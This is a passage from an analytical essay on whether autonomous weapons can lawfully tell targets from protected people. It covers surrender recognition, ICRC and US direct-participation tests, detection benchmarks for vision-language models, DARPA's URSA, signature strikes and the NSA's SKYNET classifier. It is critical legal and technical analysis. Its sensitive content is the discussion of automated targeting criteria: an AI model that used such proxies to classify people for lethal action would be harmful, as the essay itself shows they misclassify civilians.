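People on the move are harder to protect with a transmitter. Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag on every portable weapon, so that an autonomous system would attack only people who carry one. Like the presumption of civilian status, this would at least require positive evidence before an attack. But they acknowledge that every manufacturer would have to take part and that armies would have to refit every existing weapon. Soldiers would also have a strong reason not to carry a tag that marks them as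 targets, and a civilian who carries a rifle to guard his goats would have a tag too.

Software can detect some crude uses of false emblems. Devitt and colleagues point out that a system that recognises both a red cross and the outline of the tank beneath it can report the contradiction, and that records of where real medical vehicles are can help to resolve it. Someone still needs to judge the contradiction, because a genuine ambulance may be an old military vehicle. *Bombs, Bots* mentions that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for assaults and for evacuating the wounded.

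### Tests on surrender

The trials that Devitt and colleagues describe also covered surrender. Two Australian companies had software pick out a person with a white flag, another with his hands behind his head, and two people with raised hands who stood apart from a rifle. In the last case, the software could in principle follow a man from holding a gun to standing with empty hands and the gun on the ground, which is better evidence of surrender than a single frame. The published pictures are highly magnified and, again, come without error rates.

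Detecting raised hands requires enough magnification, because hands are small. If a drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres at a distance of 500 metres. A standing man seen from the side is then six pixels tall, and his hand is smaller than one pixel. At 50 metres he is about 60 pixels tall, and software has a fair chance of detecting his arms. A zoom lens can recover the detail from farther away, but the camera then captures less of the surroundings, including other soldiers who may be surrendering with him.

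Test scores for gesture recognition can also mislead when the same volunteers appear in the training and test videos, because the software may do well by having learned how those people move. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) addresses this problem for drones that look for people signalling for help. The problem would be worse in war, where nobody can film in advance how the enemy's soldiers will surrender, and where those soldiers may be limping, carrying a friend or covered in mud.

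*Bombs, Bots* claims that some existing machines can recognise surrender, based on 2015 accounts of South Korean sentry guns that are said to shout warnings and detect several signs of surrender. Those accounts describe what the guns can supposedly do, which is weaker evidence than a test.

### Surrenders to robots in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian machines in combat. At first they surrendered mostly to flying drones, and 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports that there is a lot of footage of these surrenders.

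In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in Kharkiv Oblast using only drones and ground robots. According to the brigade's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025), drones and explosive-laden robots first struck the Russian fortifications. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the survivors declared that they were surrendering, to avoid being blown up. Infantry entered the position only afterwards, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

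In January 2026, three soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. The manufacturer's video shows them approaching one by one, taking off their gear and lying down beside the machine. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, but the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes it as remotely piloted. Futurism's *Sir Render* says the robot uses AI to identify targets and that a separate drone also seems to have been watching the soldiers.

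None of these reports offers evidence that a machine recognised the surrender. If the robot was remotely piloted, a person looking at a screen decided that the three men were surrendering. Software that finds targets would, if anything, have marked them as targets. *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (Charter 97, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian maker of combat robots did not expect soldiers to surrender to its vehicles. The company is therefore unlikely to have built in software to recognise surrender.

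The two cases show that a camera can capture enough for a person to recognise surrender, so better software might learn to do the same from similar images. They also show how varied the signs are. Lying down next to a robot is a clear way to surrender, but a program that looked only for white flags and raised hands would miss it. Lying down is not a reliable sign on its own, however, because a man lying flat in a field is often taking cover.

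These cases can't be used to estimate how often surrender to a machine succeeds, because the brigade and the manufacturer released them as triumphs and would have little reason to publish film of a soldier who tried to surrender and died. Hinck and colleagues reproduce eight drone images from recent conflicts, taken just before the drones dropped their payloads. Five show wounded soldiers, medics or a soldier giving first aid. If people controlled those drones, the attacks suggest that having a human operator does not guarantee protection, whether the operator misread the picture or did not care.

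An operator also needs a connection to the robot to recognise a surrender. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) reports that communications and navigation still limit assaults by ground robots. These limits give armies an incentive to make robots more autonomous.

### Surrendering when nobody is watching

Sparrow's 2015 article was one of the first to examine in depth whether a machine could recognise surrender. He assumes that the machine can identify military targets, but concludes that it will have difficulty telling when they have surrendered. The signs vary between countries and types of unit, so the machine has to recognise the intention behind them.

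On this account, a surrendering soldier has three intentions. He intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's power, he intends the enemy to notice this, and he intends to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent. The third intention explains why surrender resembles a promise. Under the right conditions, giving the sign changes what others may do to him.

Wood replies that the law requires only a clear expression of surrender, not mind-reading. This argument works well for the standard signs but less well for improvised ones, like those of the men near Lyman, where an observer has to consider what else the behaviour could mean. Sparrow predicted that machines might need decades to interpret such scenes. That looks too pessimistic now that general-purpose AI models can describe them, but nobody has published a field test of how well those models recognise surrender.

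Feigned surrender creates a further difficulty for a machine operating alone. Suppose a unit signals surrender, the weapon breaks off its attack, and the unit then opens fire. The machine could recognise that the surrender was false. If the same unit signals surrender again an hour later, the machine has to judge whether this surrender is also false. Ignoring the signal may kill people who have really given up, while accepting it may let the unit open fire again.

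Even a sincere surrender is ambiguous when it is made to a robot that cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who have surrendered may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no troops arrive to take custody of them. Their enemies might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick. In Kharkiv, infantry arrived afterwards and prevented this problem. Some writers hold that nobody can surrender to a machine that has no means of accepting a surrender. Sparrow argues that even if that is true, the machine would still have to recognise surrender.

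Sparrow considers giving soldiers an electronic beacon that signals surrender. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could carry one, but insurgents would rarely have one. Beacons would also solve the problem of recognising surrender only if armies stopped accepting the older signs, and then a soldier with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine. He prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting in which surrender is easy to recognise, such as naval and tank warfare, or in which no accepted way to surrender exists, such as combat between aircraft.

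Sparrow thinks much depends on how long a weapon that cannot recognise surrender operates alone. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes. If the crew of the target ship surrenders in that time, their deaths are a tragedy, but whoever fired at a lawful target has done nothing wrong. Sparrow describes the torpedo as being on a "tight leash", and a submarine drone that hunts warships across a wide area as being on a "long leash". Nobody checks whether a particular crew has surrendered before the drone attacks them.

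If the duty to take precautions is owed to each person under attack, Sparrow doubts that a commander can justify using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender on the grounds that surrenders are rare and the average risk is low. He also asks whether using such a weapon breaks the ban on ordering that there be no survivors. The commander may sincerely wish that the weapon could recognise surrender, so the answer depends on whether the ban forbids only an intention to kill everyone or also requires an army to leave its enemies a way to surrender.

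## Behaviour: weapons, actions and inferred intent

In a war without uniforms, an attacker often has little to go on except what people do. Soldiers who surrender want the enemy to understand their actions, but people who plant bombs try to hide theirs. On the ICRC's reading, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities through specific acts, whatever his status or affiliation. A machine that could recognise those acts would therefore not need to identify the people carrying them out.

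### The three-part test

An act must satisfy three elements before it counts as direct participation under the ICRC's test.

An act meets the *threshold of harm* if it is likely either to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm need not happen, so a sniper who misses still meets the threshold. The act need not be violent either. Clearing the enemy's mines and tapping its commanders' phones both count. Cutting off a town's electricity does not count unless it also has a military effect.

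*Direct causation* means that the act causes the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does so. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. A worker in an arms factory does not, although no ambush could happen without weapons. Closeness to the harm in place or time suggests direct causation but does not establish it. Someone who fires a missile by remote control causes the harm directly from far away, while a cook who brings food to soldiers during a battle does not.

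To have a *belligerent nexus*, or link to the war, an act must be designed to support one side by harming the other. A shoot-out between police and bank robbers has no such link, even in a country at war. Refugees who block a road that an army needs are not participating in hostilities, but villagers who block the same road to help rebels escape are, and drone footage of the two crowds might look the same.

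Observers must infer this purpose from verifiable facts. Private motives seldom matter, so even a child or a man forced to fight by an armed group can lose protection.

None of the three elements mentions a weapon, so carrying a rifle is only ever a proxy.

### Four acts seen by a camera

The table takes four acts through the test and separates what a camera could show from what depends on purpose or context.

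| Act | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing a rifle | Visible, if the camera also shows what he is shooting at | Visible, since the bullet does the harm in one step | Depends on whom he is shooting at and why |
| Planting a bomb | The digging is visible, but often not what goes into the hole | Clear, once the observer knows it is a bomb | Depends on whom the bomb is meant for |
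| Phoning in a position | The phone is visible, but the words are not | Depends on whether the call helps a particular attack | Depends on who receives the call and what they want it for |
| Driving a supply truck | The truck is visible, but usually not its load | Depends on where the load is going and what it is for | Depends on whom the delivery serves and whether the driver knows his load |

Of the four acts, firing a rifle is the easiest for a camera to detect, which is why Wood's rule of holding fire until someone fights depends on acts like it. But video of a civilian shooting at uniformed soldiers does not quite establish that he is taking part in hostilities. If the soldiers are looting his house or attacking his family, he is defending himself against unlawful violence, which the ICRC does not count as participation. Such cases are probably a small share of all shots at soldiers,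 but a system that looked only for gunfire would misclassify all of them.

A sequence of images is much more useful than a single frame for identifying someone planting a roadside bomb. A man digging beside a road may be mending a pipe. But if he then lowers a heavy object into the hole, runs a wire to a nearby wall and covers both, few innocent explanations remain.

Observing the earlier stages perfectly would help less, because the law on them is unsettled. The ICRC says that someone who assembles a bomb in a workshop causes harm only indirectly, but its experts could not agree on whether making improvised bombs might sometimes go beyond building up a group's general capacity.

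The same experts discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where the troops were. Her case depended on how important her information was to that attack. A camera would have recorded only a woman looking through a doorway. Similarly, if someone phones in a position, an intercepted call would be far better evidence than any picture of him.

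According to the ICRC, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The enemy may still attack the second driver's truck, which is a military objective, but must weigh his probable death as harm to a civilian. A driver who does not know that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb also keeps his protection from direct attack. A drone could follow a truck to find out where it is going, but the ammunition may have arrived by the time the destination is certain.

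The United States uses a broader test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, explains that the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* also counts conduct as direct participation in hostilities if it effectively and substantially contributes to an enemy's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations". Under this test, the driver on his way to the port might be a lawful target. This would make a machine's task easier in one respect, since the classification would depend less on his destination, but only because more people could lawfully be killed.

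### When protection returns

A civilian loses protection only "for such time" as he takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC counts travel to and from an attack as part of this time, along with preparations for a specific attack, such as loading bombs onto an aircraft for a raid the next day. Participation ends when he physically separates from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and going back to other work.

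Suppose the village cook joins a single ambush. He sets out at four in the morning, fights at six, and by nine has hidden his rifle and returned to his pots. He is a lawful target for those five hours. A drone that arrives at eight records only a man walking home with a rifle, as he might after a night guarding goats. To tell the difference, the drone would need to have filmed the ambush, followed him, and kept the record long enough to interpret his walk home. It would then have to stop using that record to classify him as a target at nine, which it could do only if it detected him hiding the rifle.

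If a civilian who has taken part in one ambush joins another a week later, he loses his protection again and regains it afterwards. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and many soldiers find it absurd. The ICRC considers it an integral part of the law, not a malfunction. It argues that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next, and that attackers usually cannot establish how often he has fought before. Between attacks, soldiers may use force against him only under the rules for policing or self-defence.

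Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, objects that the ICRC's approach lets people support an armed group much as soldiers support an army, without the same risk of attack. The ICRC partly accepts the worry about fighters who pose as farmers by day. Under its approach, people who fight occasionally regain protection between attacks, but anyone with a lasting combat role in an armed group does not. The remaining dispute is about how much fighting turns an occasional participant into a member. In a 2006 case on targeted killing, Israel's government argued that the words "for such time" were not part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, but the country's Supreme Court disagreed.

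The argument has returned with Israel's campaign against people involved in the attack of 7 October 2023. Just Security quotes the defence minister, Israel Katz, as saying that Israel had pledged to eliminate everyone who led the massacre. It also cites media reports that the Israeli military's international law division regards lethal force under the law of armed conflict as "preventive". On that view, having taken part in the attack is not enough to make someone a lawful target. Many of the leaders may be lawful targets because they still belong to Hamas's armed wing. But software that matched faces to footage of the attack could identify each person correctly without establishing that he is a lawful target now.

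### Tests of weapon and violence detection

Much of the research on detecting weapons is limited to recognising the object. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one earlier project assembled more than 51,000 images but could detect only guns, and that other detectors did not cover blunt weapons or analyse behaviour.

Gun detectors are already in civilian use, and their mistakes can be dangerous. In October 2025, one at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The district's safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert. The principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert, and armed police handcuffed the boy. The software's supplier said it had worked as intended, because it was meant to pass suspicious images to a person. The incident shows that a human check can catch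 a mistake without preventing its consequences, though a single case cannot establish an error rate.

General-purpose vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, can assess what is happening in a scene as well as identify objects. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) tested several ways of using such models on 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos, of which 499 showed violence. The systems had to flag the clips that a security operator should look at. The best was a single model that received both pictures and sound. Its F1 score, which combines the share of violent clips it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.968 out of 1. Flagging every clip would have scored 0.77, because so many of them were violent.

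That strong result makes it hard to maintain that software cannot recognise violence. But the "violence" category included riots, car accidents and explosions, and the task did not involve identifying which side anyone was on. Film-makers also choose shots that make the action clear to viewers, and drone footage is not composed that way. The two people who checked a sample of the clips by hand relied on sound or speech, as well as pictures, for 86% and 94% of the clips they considered serious, and a drone high above a village picks up very little sound. However, removing sound and speech from one of the other systems reduced its score by only 0.017, so the pictures carried most of the information in these clips.

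The two human checkers had trouble mainly with clips in which violence had not yet begun, where an observer has to infer intent. Both were unsure about a clip of threatening stares, and they disagreed about one of motorcyclists closing in on a car.

Weapon detectors also caused false alarms in one of the systems. Mokhtari and colleagues examined 13 harmless clips that this system had flagged and a simpler one had not, and in eight of them it had relied on false object detections. In one case its only evidence was a supposed pistol and a supposed rocket launcher. The system had searched for weapons and retrieved a list of detections without the scene descriptions that made them implausible. The simpler system processed all the information together and discounted the detections. An autonomous weapon that searches for rifles and ignores the rest of the scene could fail in the same way.

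The definition of a threat also made a large difference. When the researchers' instructions counted giving orders as a threat, the software labelled 715 lines of dialogue as threats. When the instructions limited the definition to threats of violence, it labelled 129 lines from the same recordings.

Security footage is harder for models to interpret than film. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four fairly small models questions such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" about real recordings of thirteen kinds of crime and accident, then compared the answers with human judgements of 5,909 frames.

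| Model | Frames showing the event that it flagged | Frames not showing the event that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

No model was both sensitive and selective. InstructBLIP missed very little because it gave a positive answer almost every time. Shootings were especially difficult for the models that gave fewer positive answers. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in only about 23% of the shooting videos, perhaps because the system checked one frame per second and a single frame rarely shows a shot. Larger and newer models should do better, since two of these four date from 2023, but small models are still relevant for small drones.

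All the frames in the table came from videos of crimes and accidents. When Cavasin and colleagues ran the models on 50 ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL gave false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of frames, compared with 6% in the table. The comparison is rough, because they asked about all thirteen categories in the ordinary videos and only about the relevant one in the others. But it suggests that false alarms are more common in scenes where something is already wrong. Tests on quiet streets could therefore understate how often a system would give false alarms in a village in a civil war, which probably looks more like the crime videos.

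Some tests are about appearance rather than conduct. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark of fairness in vision-language models, includes the question "Does this person look like a threat in this image?" and another about which harmless features might lead an observer to see a threat by mistake. The second question has a sensible answer, but the first encourages a model to judge a stranger by his face and clothes. A high score on it would be little evidence that the model can tell whether someone is taking part in hostilities.

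### Challenging people to see how they respond

A sentry who is unsure about someone calls out and watches how the person responds. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes URSA, a programme to automate this, which aimed at "rapidly discriminating hostile intent" in cities. According to GCN (2018), drones and other sensors would measure how people responded to "natural or created stimuli", and software would use the responses to help deduce their intent.

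DARPA illustrated the idea with a person who approaches a military base on foot, off the usual paths. A drone broadcasts a warning. The person runs into a building, comes out on the far side and continues towards the base. A second drone sets off a flash-bang to get his attention and repeats the warning more sternly. Another shines a harmless laser in front of him. He keeps walking. The system then alerts a human supervisor and summarises what he did at each step.

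Giving warnings produces evidence that watching alone cannot. Someone who had taken a wrong turning would probably stop at the first warning. The value of this evidence depends on why harmless people might ignore a warning. Suppose 1,000 harmless people and ten attackers approach a base. If 10% of the harmless people and 80% of the attackers ignore the first warning, 100 harmless people and eight attackers keep walking, so about 7% of those who remain are attackers. If a second warning works equally well, ten harmless people and about six attackers remain, and the share of attackers rises to about 39%.

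But the second warning will work less well if people ignored the first because they are deaf or do not know the language. If that is true of 50 of the 100 harmless people, about 55 of the 100 will ignore both warnings, and attackers will make up only 10% of everyone who ignores both. Repeating a test adds little when the same thing causes it to fail each time. Varying the signal, as DARPA's example does with the flash and the laser, should help with deafness, though a flash-bang may also make harmless people run.

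"Hostile intent" is not the legal criterion either. The ICRC's experts agreed that the term belongs to rules of engagement, which armies write for their own soldiers, and they generally thought using it to define direct participation was unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous. A man who walks towards a base after three warnings has given soldiers a reason to be careful and perhaps to defend themselves, but he has not yet done anything likely to cause harm.

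*Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) names the four companies in the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology. According to Colonel Jonathan Bennett, DARPA demonstrated the system in April 2023 to leaders of the US military police, who considered using it in their own work. A demonstration like this can show that the parts work together, but not how often the system mistakes a frightened pedestrian for an attacker.

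### Signature strikes

The United States has already killed people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. In a *signature strike*, the attackers target unidentified people whose pattern of activity, or "signature", they associate with militants, whereas in a *personality strike* they know whom they are attacking. Human analysts classified the targets of signature strikes, so these strikes show how well behaviour works as a criterion even when people have surveillance drones and days to watch.

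Signature strikes were common. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, only 8% were leaders or organisers whose identities the Americans could have known beforehand. It also quotes an official who said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. The official's claim leaves out how many people who were not wanted died in those strikes, so it does not establish that the signatures worked.

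The US government kept its list of signatures secret. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples from press reports, most of which relied on anonymous officials. In Pakistan, the signatures included assembling a car bomb, training fighters, entering or leaving a known al-Qaeda compound, and travelling in a convoy that resembled those of leaders on the run. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, mentioned armed men who got into pickup trucks and headed for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave a much cruder definition, "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter and required signs of a plot against Americans.

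Heller defends machines against the charge that they cannot read minds, but he is much more critical of these signature strikes in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013). The law does not require attackers to know a target's name, and soldiers seldom do. In a lecture, Heller set out a two-part test for each strike (reported in UCLA International Institute, 2013). The signature must be legally sufficient to make the person a target, and the attackers must have enough evidence that the person was really doing it. The first part concerns whether the proxy fits the legal criterion, and the second whether the sensors have established the proxy.

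Heller assessed fourteen signatures and found five legally adequate: planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives, and being in an al-Qaeda compound or training camp. Four were inadequate: being a man of military age in an area of terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and, in territory that al-Qaeda controls, riding in a truck with other armed men or being in a "suspicious" compound. The other five depended on the details. For example, "facilitating" terrorism might mean guiding fighters to an attack, which is direct participation, or giving them lodging, which is not.

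Several of the adequate signatures identify an object rather than a person. Bombs, weapons and the trucks that carry them are military objectives, so an army may attack them whoever is nearby, provided the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. But the driver may still be a civilian, for example one taking ammunition to a port. If a system learned from such a lawful strike that transporting weapons is a sign of a fighter, it could misclassify civilian drivers.

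Heller doubted that the United States usually had enough evidence to show that a target matched even a good signature. Drones struggled to tell individuals apart in crowded towns and under trees. To confirm that someone belonged to an armed group, analysts would need to follow him over time and combine the footage with intercepted messages and informants' reports. Most targets were too junior to justify that effort, and the strikes often took place where the United States was unlikely to have informants or intercepts.

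Two attacks show how the errors arose. In March 2011 missiles hit a large gathering of men at Datta Khel in Pakistan and killed about forty people. American officials described them as militants, but local people and later investigations said that most were elders and others who had met to settle a dispute over a mine. The drone correctly showed that the men had gathered, but their purpose was different from the one inferred. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The compound did belong to al-Qaeda, a signature Heller considers adequate. The government said it had watched the site for hundreds of hours, but the camera footage could not show who was locked inside.

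Nobody can calculate a reliable error rate from such cases, partly because of how the government counted the dead. CFR's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a *New York Times* passage describing a method that counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under that method, most mistaken killings would be recorded as combatant deaths.

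By 2023 the United States had largely phased out signature strikes, according to *Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023). The practice has since returned in a similar form. CNN reported, in a story carried by the broadcaster KRDO, that officials briefing members of Congress on more recent attacks admitted they did not know the names of the dead or exactly where their vehicles were going. The officials had labelled the dead "enemy killed in action" because their actions fitted an intelligence profile of "terrorist" activity. One person familiar with a briefing asked what war the officials were talking about. If there was no armed conflict, the stricter rules of human rights law apply instead of the test for direct participation. Heller concluded that most signature strikes permitted by the law of war would be unlawful under those rules.

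## Contracts, roles and membership inferred from data

At any moment, most of the people an army may lawfully attack are not fighting. They are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a camera cannot record membership. States keep lists of their soldiers, but armed groups seldom keep lists that an opponent can read, so the opponent has to infer membership from what people do for the group or from data about their habits and contacts.

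### Enlistment

For regular armies, the criterion is simple because domestic law determines who is a member. According to the ICRC, membership ends when a soldier leaves active duty and returns to civilian life, whether the army has discharged him or made him an inactive reservist. In principle, a machine could classify soldiers by looking them up in personnel records.

An attacker who wants to identify soldiers from an enemy army's payroll must first obtain the file, and it goes out of date. Suppose the attacker steals the payroll of an army of 100,000 and uses it a year later, after 15,000 of the soldiers have left. Those 15,000 people are now civilians, so 15% of the list is wrong even though every entry was correct when the army wrote it. The list also includes medics and omits recent recruits. The attacker still has to link each name to a face, a phone or a house, and could kill a soldier's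 son by mistake if the son now uses his father's old phone.

Militias that fight for a state are harder to classify, since domestic law usually does not regulate who belongs to them. The ICRC judges membership by what each person does, the same test it applies to non-state armed groups.

### Contractors and civilian employees

An enlisted army cook and a cook employed by a catering company can work at the same stove. Nothing about the cooking distinguishes them, but the enemy may lawfully target only the enlisted cook.

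The contract leads to the correct classification in this case, but it isn't the criterion. The ICRC holds that contractors join the armed forces if a state formally incorporates them or gives them a continuous combat function, regardless of their paperwork. Domestic law may also classify contractors differently for its own purposes. A civilian contract is still a fairly good proxy for civilian status, because the great majority of contractors do work that clearly does not involve fighting.

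A contract is a much worse proxy for the status of armed guards. A guard who drives thieves away from a fuel depot is protecting it against crime. If he defends the same depot against enemy soldiers, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, though his rifle, post and contract are the same. The ICRC accepts that the line between the two can be thin. If the state has hired him specifically to fight off enemy attacks, he may have a continuous combat function and be a lawful target even when no attack is under way. A database of contracts might record "site security" both for him and for a guard hired only to prevent theft.

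Civilians whom a state formally authorises to accompany its forces become prisoners of war if captured, but the enemy is not allowed to target them. A system that learned to identify combatants from lists of prisoners of war would wrongly classify these civilians as combatants.

### Two tests for membership of an armed group

The ICRC rejects any test of membership based on family ties or "abstract affiliation", because such tests invite error and abuse. It also distinguishes an armed group from the wider movement it fights for, which may have political and humanitarian wings. Its own test is whether a person has a continuous combat function, which covers preparing or commanding acts of direct participation as well as carrying them out. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can count as a member before his first attack. But someone who trained with the group and then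 went home, like a reservist, remains a civilian until the group calls him back.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) casts a wider net. It treats people as lawful targets if they are formally or functionally part of a hostile armed group, on the grounds that members share the group's hostile intent and that the group can give any of them a combat role at any time. Its long list of possible signs of membership includes:

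- using a rank or title, swearing loyalty to the group, or wearing its clothing or markings;
- appearing in membership lists, identity cards or applications;
- following the group's directions;
- doing work for the group like that of a state's combat or support troops;
- taking part in hostilities often or intensively;
- entering safe houses, camps or bases that the group closes to outsiders;
- travelling along clandestine routes that the group uses, or with its members in remote places.

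Some of these signs, such as taking part in hostilities often, are close to being the criterion itself. Others are only proxies, including those a machine could detect most easily. A drone or a phone network can record that a man took a certain mountain road and slept in a certain house, but it can't record whether he swore an oath.

Maddocks, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, questions the source of these proxies in *A Living Document* (2024). The Manual supports several of them with US court cases about prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. In one, the judges called a stay at an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership. But states may detain people on wider grounds than they may kill them. A stay at a guesthouse that only al-Qaeda recruits would visit is also stronger evidence of membership than a stay at one run by a group that governs a whole province,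 where travellers may have nowhere else to sleep.

The two tests agree about fighters but can give different answers about the people around them.

| Person | ICRC test | US indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Member for as long as he keeps the role | Member until he clearly leaves the group |
| Recruiter | Civilian, unless his role also includes direct participation | Probably a member, since he follows the group's directions and state armies have recruiters too |
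| Cook | Civilian, with the same exception | Probably a member if he is integrated into the group, but unclear if he only supplies food |
| Tax collector | Civilian, with the same exception | Unclear, since he follows the group's directions but does work that soldiers do not normally do |

Some of the people whom a system correctly flagged under the American indicators would therefore be false positives under the ICRC's test.

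Maddocks criticizes both approaches. She objects that the ICRC's test generally leaves a group's full-time bomb-makers with civilian protection, even though the group could hardly operate without them. The American approach corrects this, but she thinks it goes too far, because it could treat people as targets for work that would leave them civilians if they did it for a state. For example, the tax collector might lose the protection that a civilian official working with a state's army keeps. She still considers the American approach reasonable overall and mainly wants a narrower list of indicators.

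The tests also differ on how people leave a group. The Department of Defense puts the burden on a former member to show the opposing forces that he has left, for instance by joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. Time away from the group counts only in combination with other signs. Maddocks points out that someone who still lives under the group's control may be unable to do any of this safely. A machine that follows this rule will keep classifying a man as a member if he has gone home and stayed quiet, because he has produced no data showing that he left.

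### "Concrete and objectively verifiable facts"

At an ICRC expert meeting in November 2006, participants discussed a draft of the organization's guidance that required "concrete and objectively verifiable facts" as evidence that someone had a lasting combat role. Melzer's *Fourth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* records a dispute about whether an army could ever obtain such facts.

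One expert thought the phrase set the bar too high, since commanders always act on the information reasonably available to them. He described a soldier watching through binoculars as the same person keeps lookout at the same place every day. The soldier might work out which group the lookout is helping, but not how permanently he belongs to it. Another expert said that in his operational work he had never seen an army able to target someone on the proposed basis, because the necessary intelligence did not exist.

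The organisers replied that the law could not make up for a shortage of intelligence. They required the attacker to have an honest and reasonable belief that the facts existed, but not proof beyond question or a full record of each member's activities. The usual precautions and presumption of protection still applied.

Several experts argued that it is much easier to establish that someone belongs to a group than to establish what that person does for it. An army can often find a group's camp and observe what happens there, but few states could identify the role of every person inside. Some experts would therefore have treated everyone in a remote insurgent camp as a target unless there was information to the contrary, partly because even a cook would probably pick up a weapon if the camp were attacked. Others called this unacceptable because the same reasoning, applied to governments, would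 make targets of munitions workers and many other civilians who support a war effort.

Melzer also reports that, according to an expert with counter-insurgency experience, soldiers who lack intelligence about a person's role can respond to specific acts instead. In Iraq in July 2006, American snipers saw two men digging holes beside a highway during a curfew, joining the holes with a wire and unloading boxes into them. The snipers opened fire without knowing whether the men belonged to any group, and the next morning soldiers found two bombs.

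The guidance the ICRC published in 2009 calls for applying the test with information that is "practically available" and that the attacker can reasonably regard as reliable. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the abandoned draft, but it does not specify how reliable an inference from data must be. The Department of Defense uses a phrase close to the draft's, "concrete and verifiable facts", but for evidence that a man has left an armed group.

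### Searching a population for a few fighters

If an army can't observe roles directly, it can collect data on everybody and search for people who resemble known members. Even a very accurate search will produce many false positives, because most people are not members.

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. A classifier that finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,800 fighters and 9,980 other people. Only about 15% of the people flagged would be fighters. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the classifier would still flag 1,800 fighters but only 998 others, and about 64% of the people flagged would be fighters.

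In general, if a fraction π of the population are fighters, and the classifier flags a fraction *s* of fighters and a fraction *f* of everyone else, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

For 95% of the flagged people in this region to be fighters, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.0095%, or one civilian in 10,500. A developer who tested the classifier on 30,000 known civilians and got no false alarms still could not be 95% confident that it met this standard.

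Narrowing the search helps more. If intelligence officers pick out a district of 20,000 people that contains 1,000 of the fighters, the original classifier, with its 1% false alarm rate, flags 900 fighters and 190 others, so about 83% of the flags are correct. But the army misses every fighter outside the district. As with repeated warnings at a base, the gain also shrinks if both steps err for the same reason, such as a civilian having many contacts among fighters.

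### SKYNET

The best-documented attempt at such a search is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Edward Snowden leaked slides dated June 2012, which appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) and describe a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders.

The NSA began with the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. Its software computed 80 features for each phone, describing the owner's movements, calls and contacts. According to The Intercept (2015), the software looked for behaviour such as frequent changes of SIM card or handset, receiving calls without making any, and overnight trips. It then scored the phones using a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their results.

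The programme had only seven examples to learn from, each a pairing of a phone number with a SIM card that a known courier had used. The NSA left out one pair at a time, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen phones. The NSA assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. With the threshold set so that the software missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

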